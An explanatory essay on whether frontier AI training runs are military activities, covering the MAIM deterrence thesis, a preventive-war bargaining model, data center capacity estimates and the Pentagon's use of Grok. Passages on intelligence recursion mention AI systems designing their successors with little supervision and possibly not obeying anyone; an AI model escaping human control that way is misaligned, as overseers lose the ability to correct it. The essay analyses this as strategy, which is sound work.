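# Is a Frontier AI Training Run a Military Activity?

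## What does it mean to call a training run a military activity?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. A *frontier training run* is the enormous computation, done on many thousands of specialized chips, that produces or substantially improves one of these models. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta carry out these runs. A *training cluster* is the set of linked chips used for a run, along with their buildings, power and cooling. Most of the largest known clusters are in the United States, on sites that private companies own.

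Armed forces also use AI models, and some of their computing runs on commercial machines. A *defense workload* is any computing done for armed forces or military intelligence, whoever owns the machines. A government that wanted to keep its AI industry out of a war might therefore try *workload separation*, which means running defense workloads and frontier training in separate facilities.

Some strategists think this would leave the main danger in place, because a rival state has reason to fear what may come out of a leading training cluster even if no soldier ever uses the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI-safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, gives a version of this view. Its thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance and that this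 threat can deter such bids. The strongest form of the view is the *potential claim*: a training run is a military activity because of what it may produce, whatever its present use or location.

### What the chips do

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. At the start of a run the weights are random, so the output is noise. In *pretraining*, the chips process huge quantities of text and other data. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make that error less likely. This repeats for weeks or months.

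The chips share this work and must constantly exchange their corrections, so a slow connection anywhere can hold up the rest. A training cluster therefore tends to be in one place. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in the news item *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center*, Elon Musk's company had planned in 2026 to train its best models across three campuses around Memphis, but ran into delays linking one of them, Colossus 1, to the other two, more than ten miles away. The sources also blamed aging network equipment, so the episode shows that distance makes training harder, but not that it makes training impossible.

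A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably carry out tasks. To address this, the developer uses *reinforcement learning*, giving the model problems, such as repairing a piece of software, and letting it make many attempts. An automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights and puts it through *evaluation*, a set of tests for useful skills and dangerous ones, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Developers can forecast some of the results, but they often learn what the model can do only at this stage, and outside rivals know even less.

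*Inference* is running a finished model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests or carry out tasks. One request needs far fewer chips than a training run does, so a company can spread inference over many sites. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare training to designing and prototyping combat aircraft, and inference to flying them every day. The comparison is good up to a point, but designing and flying aircraft take different equipment, whereas the same chips can train a model in March and serve it to customers in April. The two also mix within a training run, since a model does inference when it produces attempts for reinforcement learning or takes a test.

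Training and inference also do not look reliably different from outside. Clancy and Naugle estimate that a rack of training servers draws 100 kilowatts or more and a rack of inference servers 15 to 30, but they add that inference for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, is approaching the intensity of training. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found from Huawei's documents that its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses servers designed for both jobs. They used satellite images to count the site's cooling towers and estimate how much computing it could do, but cooling towers do not reveal what the computing is for.

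### Who runs the largest clusters

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electrical power available to computing hardware. It puts Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Roughly 80% of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real order of the top three could be different.

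Chips differ in how much computing they deliver per watt, so ranking sites by computing capacity gives a different order from ranking them by power. The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The table gives recent estimates for some leading American sites and one of China's largest.

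| Site | Owner | Users | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,112,000 (August 2026) |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 (May 2026) |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 (March 2026) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 (May 2026) |
| Horinger | Huawei | Probably many | 81,000 (November 2026) |

The figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which puts the cost of the site so far at $35.8 billion. The Horinger figure, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, comes from Cottier and Bye, and the rest are from Epoch AI. All of these figures will soon be out of date, because the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

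The owner and the user of a site in the table are often different companies, and the user can change by contract. Anthropic, for example, now rents Colossus 1, which Musk's company had meant for its own models. The table lists no armed forces as users, but it also leaves out the users' own customers. A defense ministry that buys a model from Anthropic or OpenAI could have its requests answered at one of these sites without appearing in such a record.

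A site also does not necessarily correspond to one training run. Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many workloads in parallel or have its chips divided among several users. A "training cluster" may be one hall of a campus, while the next hall runs online shopping services.

### Three senses of "military"

The word "military" can attach to a cluster in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

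A cluster is military in the sense of *present use* if armed forces run work on it now. Anyone who could see the contracts and job logs could determine this. If an army rents a hall to train a target-recognition system, that hall becomes military, but a neighboring hall used for a chatbot remains civilian.

*Intended future use* concerns what the trained model is for. Suppose a company is training a model under an agreement to deliver it to the air force next year. The model is intended for the air force even though no officer has touched the machines and the weights may still be close to useless. Evidence of that intention would come from procurement plans, budgets and what the people in charge have said to one another.

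A run is military by *potential* if the resulting model could shift the balance of power between states, whatever anyone intends to do with it. A company's sincere promise never to sell to an army would not change that, because a government could later compel the company to hand over the weights, or new management could abandon the promise. The evidence is a forecast of what the model will be able to do and what a state could do with it.

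Most English speakers would be reluctant to call something a military *activity* on that last ground alone, and would call it militarily important instead. To that extent, the potential claim is a proposal about how to use words, and someone could reject the wording and still share the worry. The worry has consequences of its own, which are easier to test when the reasoning is laid out in steps.

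### The argument in steps

1. A frontier model may give the state that controls it a decisive military advantage. (Empirical.)
2. Whatever may give a state such an advantage is a strategic asset, and so is the facility that produces it. (Strategic.)
3. Rivals target strategic assets. (Strategic.)
4. Therefore, removing defense workloads from a training cluster does not remove a rival's reason to attack it.

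Hendrycks and colleagues offer support for the empirical premise by describing superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". But by superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas the premise is about frontier models, and most frontier runs produce a model somewhat better than the one before. Applying their claim to frontier runs requires the further assumption that any given run might produce superintelligence, or a system that goes on to design it. The strength of the premise then depends on how large a chance the word "may" implies. If one in a thousand is enough, the premise is nearly certain to be true but says very little.

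Many people now call these sites strategic assets, but they do not all mean the same thing. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, say that the largest AI campuses will become "national-level strategic assets in need of defense". Much of their case is that whole economies will come to depend on a few dozen sites. This would be a reason to worry even about a campus that only runs inference for banks, and it would still hold if models stopped improving. This argument therefore supports the potential claim less than the shared vocabulary suggests.

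In the premise about rivals, "target" can have a weak sense, putting a site on a list, or a strong one, striking it. Clancy and Naugle recall that Cold War planners kept target lists of airfields and missile silos, and the superpowers never struck most of what was on those lists. They do write that as AI becomes an instrument of national power "data centers become strategic targets", and they cite Iranian strikes on Amazon sites in March 2026, but those sites were hosting cloud services. They also assume in their model that AI will become an instrument of national power, so the model is not evidence that it will.

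Even if its premises hold, the argument leaves open whether workload separation would remove other reasons to attack, such as the wish to cut off an army's AI in the middle of a campaign. But it would explain why the customer's identity might matter less than one would expect. When Hendrycks and colleagues discuss which data centers rivals should spare, they contrast destabilizing AI projects with sites that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". A frontier training site with no military customer could easily count as destabilizing.

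None of the premises is a legal claim. To conclude that a rival *may* attack, one would have to add a premise such as that a facility whose product may give a decisive military advantage is a military objective. A military objective is an object that may lawfully be attacked in war because it contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The other steps don't support the added premise, so it needs a legal justification.

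A cluster can be feared, worth attacking, or lawful to attack without being all three. A rival may fear what a training run will produce and still not attack, because it expects retaliation or because the developer has a saved copy of the weights and could resume elsewhere within weeks. A rival may also judge that a strike would benefit it even though the law forbids one. In wartime, an army's small server room may be a lawful target even if the other side does not fear it.

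### Campus North and Campus South

A hypothetical case helps to keep these distinct. A state's leading AI company owns two campuses 300 kilometers apart. Campus North rents computing to banks, retailers and hospitals. It also runs a finished model for the army, which uses it to plan supply routes and sort intelligence reports. Campus South has more chips and is used only to train the company's next frontier model. It has no defense customer, and the company has not decided whether it will ever offer the model to the army.

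This state has separated its workloads about as cleanly as possible. North is military by present use, at least in the halls that handle the army's requests, and South is civilian. South's status by intended use depends on a decision the company hasn't made yet, and one signed contract would change it immediately, without moving any chips. South is the more military of the two by potential, since the next model may do things that the one at North cannot.

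A rival that wanted to hurt the army this month would consider striking North, while one worried about the balance of power three years from now would consider striking South. Moving the army's work to North has not reassured the second rival. But a strike on South might not achieve much. If North has enough chips with fast enough links between them, the company could stop serving its retailers, load the last saved copy of the weights and continue the run there. In that case South is a less valuable target than it seemed, and the rival has a new reason to fear North.

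## Why would a rival fear a training run that no army is using?

A rival might fear Campus South even though its model does not exist yet and no army has ordered it. Hendrycks and colleagues give the fullest account of why. Their argument is about superintelligence and depends largely on timing. Once a state uses such a system militarily, it may be too late for rivals to respond, so they have reason to worry while the model is still being trained.

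### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Suppose that only one state has AI systems that outdo the best human scientists and engineers. It could run thousands of copies to work on missile defense, drones, cyberweapons and whatever else its military wanted. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the speed at which such a state could develop and field new weapons matters more than any single weapon. A rival could probably copy or counter one new missile within a few years, but it would have a much harder time against a state that fielded each breakthrough before anyone had countered the last. They add that such a state might even find a way around nuclear deterrence, which protects a weaker nuclear power from a stronger one.

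This would matter less if several states got there at about the same time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues think a short lead could still become a lasting one through *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. Suppose the leading state reaches that pace and its rival reaches it six months later. By then the leader is five years ahead, measured in research at the old pace. The rival stays that far behind even though its own research has sped up, and it falls further behind if newer systems speed up the leader's research even more.

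A rival would also have reason to worry that the leader might lose control of what it built. People would supervise very little of the work during a recursion, and the resulting systems might not obey anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that losing control would endanger the developer's allies as well as its enemies. A friendly or clumsy leading state therefore would not much reassure a rival.

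The weakest step in this argument is probably the one from fast research to usable military power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, notes that someone has to validate discoveries and manufacture goods, and expects many advantages to take years to become tangible. Nuclear deterrence may also be hard to overcome. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks an attempt to disable a rival's whole arsenal would probably fail and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. If so, a state far ahead in AI might still not dare to attack.

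The argument also fits training runs imperfectly. Thousands of AI systems working as researchers are finished models answering requests, so a large part of a recursion would be inference. The systems would need chips for experiments and for training their successors, but Campus North could do much of the remaining work. A rival that took the argument seriously would worry about any very large concentration of chips under one company's control, including one the company described as an inference site.

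### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act before a rival finishes its training run. Their ladder of possible responses runs from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest response and escalate only if the rival carried on, so the rival would have several chances to stop. If MAIM works as a deterrent, states won't need to escalate very far.

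MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks because of what its rival is building, even if the rival has not attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Mazarr considers it a serious flaw. In his view, the superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first.

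The thesis includes a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the arrangement more stable, for example by agreeing on thresholds and allowing inspections. Only the prediction bears on whether a rival would fear a training run, and someone could believe it even if they thought the recommendation was reckless.

### Why a promise would not settle the matter

A leading state could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use superintelligence against them. Both sides would gain if the promise held, since war destroys things they could otherwise divide. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. If one state has an 80% chance of winning, for instance, it could take roughly 80% of what is at stake, and both would avoid the losses of war.

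Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a settlement. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Fearon traced preventive war to the commitment problem. On this account, a rival's growing power does not cause war by itself, because a rising state that could commit to its future behavior could offer the declining state enough to prevent an attack. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

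Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes how an expected shift in power can lead to war. To avoid an attack, the state that is weaker today has to promise its stronger adversary at least as much as the adversary could secure by using force now. Once the weak state becomes strong, it may want to break that promise, and it certainly will if the shift in power is large and rapid enough. The adversary can see this coming, so it uses force while it is still stronger.

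The United States might sincerely promise China that it would never use a superintelligent system to overthrow the Chinese government. But once it had the system, ordinary international pressure might no longer restrain it, and a later president might see the promise differently. As a possible remedy, Delaney considers training the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor system without the same restriction. The United States might be reluctant to bind itself so tightly, and China would need some way to confirm that it had done so. Guest (2026) sketches other ways for the United States to show restraint, arguing that adversaries who perceived a severe threat might take extreme preventive action even if the feared shift in power turned out to be technically impossible.

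### When would war pay?

A small model shows how large the feared shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. The declining state can go to war now, with a probability *p* of winning the whole benefit from then on, and the war costs it *c* in every period. It values each period at *d* times the one before, where *d* is less than 1, so a benefit of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total. War now is worth

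(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If the declining state waits, the most that the rising state can give it today is the entire benefit, 1. By the next period, the training run has delivered with probability *q*, and in that case the declining state's chance of winning a war has dropped by *D*. From then on the rising state concedes only what the declining state could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

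1 + *d*(*p* − *c* − *qD*) / (1 − *d*).

The declining state prefers war when

*d*·*q*·*D* > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*).

The left side is the expected loss of future position, and the right side is what the state gives up by fighting today when it could have had everything for one period.

If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, war now is worth 3 and waiting is worth at most 3.7 − 9*qD*, so the declining state does better by going to war if *qD* exceeds about 0.078. If success would cut its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, then *D* is 0.3, and war is the better choice whenever *q*, the chance of success, is above about 0.26. The state would therefore go to war even over a training run that it expected to fail, as long as *q* was above that threshold. Whether the claim that a frontier model "may" bring a decisive advantage is a reason for war depends on how likely that advantage is. With these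 numbers, a one in four chance is nearly enough, while one in a thousand is far too low.

If the cost of war rises to 0.45, war is worth only 0.5, while waiting can bring 1 today. The declining state then never attacks, even if it expects to get nothing in any later period. The formula needs care here because a state can always decline to fight. Its later payoff therefore cannot fall below zero, and a *D* larger than *p* − *c* does it no further harm. With *d* and *p* as in the example, war is never better than waiting once *c* reaches 0.4.

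The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | *qD* must exceed | *q* needed if *D* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.078 | 0.26 |
| More patient state (*d* = 0.99) | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| More costly war (*c* = 0.45) | Out of reach | No *q* is enough |
| Generous rising state | 0.48 | No *q* is enough |

The last row is a check against Powell, who says the rising state is certain to renege only if the shift is large and rapid enough. In the inequality, it always reneges and drives the hardest possible bargain. Suppose instead that it later offers its rival the best terms it would still prefer to fighting, and that it would also lose 0.2 per period in a war. Then a shift of 0.3 never justifies war, even if the shift is certain. So the low threshold in the original example comes largely from a pessimistic assumption about how the winner of the AI race would behave.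 That assumption may be reasonable under MAIM, but it is about politics and does not follow from the technology.

The speed of the shift matters just as much. If the same loss of 0.3 arrives over ten periods, at 0.03 each, the declining state never passes the threshold, because each step is too small to be worth a war. Mazarr's main reason for doubting MAIM is similar. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one state absolute dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a sudden shift, because a recursion would pack years of progress into a short time. Much of the strategic dispute depends on which forecast is right.

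The model also leaves a lot out. It assumes that both states are rational and agree on the numbers, and that the winner of the war takes everything permanently. Its most important omission is that it covers only war, not a limited strike on one site. A limited strike would be less destructive, but it would at best delay the developer, and the attacker would face the same decision again when the developer rebuilt or moved the run elsewhere.

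### How likely is sabotage?

Delaney has tried to estimate what China would actually do, assuming that the United States is ahead. The estimate has three premises:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. This means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. (About 70%.)
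2. If so, China will act against American AI development and delay it by at least six months. (About 60%.)
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. (About 60%.)

Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly 25%. By Delaney's definitions, this is the chance that China delays AI development by at least six months and the United States then gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance of the delay alone, but that is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, because the premise about Chinese action already includes the delay.

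Delaney counts cyberattacks as action and thinks more severe actions are much less likely, so neither figure is the probability of a missile hitting a data center. The 70% concerns an American monopoly on superintelligence, not the next ordinary frontier run. All three numbers are one analyst's judgments, but they show that someone who takes the argument seriously can think that China would probably be afraid and that the full sequence would probably not happen.

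### The price of attacking a nuclear power

Fear of escalation is the most obvious reason for a frightened state to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. A missile strike on American soil would presumably be even more dangerous, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

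Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier argued that the threat was not credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development is vulnerable today because it needs huge, expensive facilities that companies can't easily put underground. Both sides may be right, since an attacker might have to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a country's whole AI industry but only one to interrupt a single training run.

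On escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, states that agreed on thresholds and moved up an escalation ladder step by step would be less likely to blunder into war than states that improvised. That is a reasonable defense of the recommendation, but it gives little support to the prediction. If war between nuclear powers is as destructive as most people think, *c* is far too high for fighting to be worthwhile. This objection is weaker against covert sabotage, for which *c* is lower and which the attacker can deny.

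Wildeford and Delaney also point out that, under current norms, training a model is an ordinary commercial activity and bombing a data center is highly abnormal. Hendrycks and Khoja, who think that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, expect these norms to change once governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted that doctrine after they had seen what nuclear weapons do, and a state that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to act before anyone had seen one.

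### Catching up instead

A state that fears falling behind can work on its own AI or steal someone else's. A finished AI model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. In the model above, a rival that expects to keep up expects a small *D*, so it has no reason to fight.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply with the recursion argument that if a leader automated its research, it could pull away faster than anyone could follow. They add that states can't stake their security on this being wrong, since most frontier AI companies are planning for it. Delaney notes that even if China had the same models as the leader, it might lack the chips to compete. The campus at Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so far fewer copies of a stolen AI model could run there to do research.

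Some rivals cannot catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. The usual focus on China may therefore understate the danger, because China is closest behind the leader and so has the best chance of catching up instead of attacking.

### Judging a run from the outside

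To decide whether to act, a rival must estimate *q* and *D* from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for an intelligence service to follow, and many laboratories are pursuing it at once.

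A country can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is about to pull ahead, when China is in fact preparing a national cloud service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a new model design and find out too late. If each side knows that the other might attack on poor evidence, each has a reason to attack first. Spying makes matters worse, because a spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its technology.

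In *Refining MAIM*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, David Abecassis adds that even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. AI's effect on research also grows gradually, so a state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must see a violation before it can make a convincing threat, and it needs inspections to see one.

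Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested the limit by taking down its power grid. They still offer recursion as a useful threshold, and say that by most projections, recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Governments could clarify the rest by talking, and a rival would learn from low-level sabotage that it had gone too far.

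This answers the complaint about vague lines better than the complaint about poor information. A leader may well become more cautious if it doesn't know where the line is. But vagueness doesn't help the state that has to decide whether to strike, which must still work out whether the building in the satellite photograph is being used to attempt superintelligence or to build a better chatbot. That state will probably judge by what it can see, the size of the site, and so fear large training clusters whether or not that fear is justified.

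Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that a world of mutual sabotage threats stays stable only if states can monitor and disrupt one another's AI projects. They judged that both conditions probably held at the time, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Such a world would also need an odd level of security at AI companies, enough to keep out terrorists but not rival governments.

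### Would the threat stop anyone?

Even if a rival can find the right run and is willing to attack it, the leading state might still carry on. Rehman and colleagues argue that giving up a program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it has little to lose by trying. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack, which is a reason to hurry.

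Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delay. Developers watch a run's progress closely and can return to an earlier saved copy of the weights. Abecassis reports that teams in tabletop exercises about an AI race often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept going at a slower pace. None of the exercises Abecassis had seen ended with AI development halted. Such games are weak evidence, since the outcome depends on what the organizers decide sabotage can do. But if they are roughly right, a state that believed its survival was at stake would accept the delay, and its rival would have to threaten something worse, outside the AI industry, which brings back the problem of escalation.

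In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat can be useful even against a state that intends to race at any cost. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. It might choose a less alarming route than a recursion. And if it ignored every warning, the others would know that it would not be deterred. This is all plausible, but it is more modest than the original paper's claim that no power would dare to bid for monopoly. A threat that slows the leader by a few months might still satisfy a rival that is a few months behind, but it would not satisfy one with no program of its own.

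Some of the critics would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and that the United States disperse and protect its AI facilities so that no first strike could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. These proposals would make a strike less rewarding but would not necessarily make the rival less afraid. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against heavy protection because a rival might read it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

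### What Chinese officials and analysts think

Most of this debate is among Americans reasoning about what a Chinese leader ought to conclude. Hendrycks and Khoja say one should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. The available reports suggest that Chinese analysts are paying attention but do not see the situation as MAIM describes it. According to Mazarr, most accounts agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, think the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model, and see a long-term advantage in releasing models openly. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

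NIPP, an American defense policy think tank, holds that China knows it is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, and knows it would gain if everyone else slowed down. This is compatible with Mazarr's account, because a government can know it is behind and want its competitor to slow down without thinking its survival is at stake. But these are American readings of Chinese opinion, and the few people who would decide on an attack could privately hold quite different views.

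Opinion may also be shifting. Mazarr wrote before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. According to the news article *MAD problem*, Chinese state media were skeptical at first but later called its hacking ability unprecedented. A Russian broadcaster considered it "worse than a nuclear bomb". The article also describes people in the United States and China quietly considering whether the two countries could agree on safeguards, though neither country wants to slow down first. This alarm over a company's model gives some support to the idea that a rival can fear AI that no army is using. But Mythos was already finished, and the commentators were worried about what it could do to computer systems right away. A government could share that worry without fearing the next training run enough to attack it.

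## Does a commercial training run produce military capability?

A commercial training run produces a file of weights, which an army can do little with until someone builds it into the systems that officers use. Whether a rival should fear the run at Campus South therefore depends partly on how long that work takes and how much of the military value comes from that work. The best-documented case is Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. A Pentagon official described the American military's use of Grok in a sworn statement prompted by a lawsuit over air pollution.

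### From weights to targets

The Pentagon uses a version of Grok called the Grok Gov Model. The news site Common Dreams quotes Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products. Adapting a model can mean training it further on government material, changing which requests it refuses, or just giving it different standing instructions, but each method starts with the commercial model. When xAI announced its government business, it offered national security customers Grok 4, then its most advanced model.

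The department must then approve the model for its classified networks, which carry Secret and Top Secret information. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that xAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that Grok would operate inside the department's network, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on March 3 that xAI had reached a deal for classified systems, at most about eight months after the contract.

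Next, engineers connect the model to software that officers already use. For Grok this was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources. Senior American officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons to use against them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The project behind Maven began nearly a decade ago, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. The Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first model to power the system, so Maven could already use a language model when Grok was added.

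| Step | What it adds | Use outside government | Time in Grok's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | General abilities | Almost unlimited | Weeks to months |
| Adaptation | A government version | Probably considerable | Not public |
| Approval | Permission to handle secrets | None | At most eight months from the contract |
| Integration | Links to intelligence and weapons data | None | At most about four months for Grok, but nearly a decade for Maven |
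| Operations | Decisions about real targets | None | Days |

The product becomes distinctively military at the integration stage. A tax office could use the adapted model, and diplomats could use one approved for classified information, but only an armed force or an intelligence service has a use for a model connected to a list of targets. If xAI had retrained Grok heavily for combat, it would be more accurate to say that the product became military at the adaptation stage. The government's lawyers quoted Stanley as saying that the Gov Model has "features found in no other frontier AI model", but they did not name any of those features.

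The times in the table also vary widely. The Pentagon spent years building Maven and then added a second company's model within months. An army can probably benefit from each new frontier model soon after its release if it already has such a system, but gains little otherwise.

### The Southaven lawsuit

Colossus 2, xAI's largest site, gets much of its electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's allegations that xAI installed the turbines without permits and that the first 27 could generate at least 495 megawatts. That is about half the power Epoch AI estimates the site's computers can draw. By June there were 57 turbines,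 according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, and xAI expected to finish a permanent power plant early in 2027.

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court on June 15 to let it join the case and then to dismiss it. The department mainly argued that, under the separation of powers, enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch, so private citizens cannot continue a suit that the government wants stopped. It also argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations.

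They relied for this on Stanley's declaration, which described Grok's continued operation as "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley gave the example of Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Within 96 hours, American forces had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets, which Stanley described as a testament to the efficiency that the Grok Gov Model made possible. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported by the Arms Control Association.

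Stanley, a senior defense official, also linked future commercial training runs to military strength in a court document. According to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026), Stanley warned that closing the power plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train and develop future versions of Grok. If xAI could not keep improving the model, Stanley argued, the department would be less able to carry out its mission and keep pace with adversaries.

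The Justice Department's filing in defense of xAI's gas turbines describes Grok as one of four advanced proprietary models that can support "national security applications" in general, and one of three suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Gizmodo reported both figures correctly, but The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reported that four models support operations on those networks.

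Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not dismiss it. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, quotes Brown as finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would give the government that power. Four days later the Justice Department, again citing the military's use of Grok, asked the court to declare that the suit could not proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On October 30 Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit and rejected its argument that the turbines needed no permits because they were mobile.

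The case is therefore going ahead. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and no court has tested Stanley's account. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) summarizes the October 19 ruling as a decision about what the statute allows. The government's lawyers had argued that the court should not review their reasons at all.

### What the government's word is worth

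Stanley was speaking under oath about the department's own operations, so there is little reason to doubt that the military uses Grok, a commercially trained model, in the Maven targeting system or that officials consider the model valuable. It is much less clear how much Grok contributed to those 2,000 strikes.

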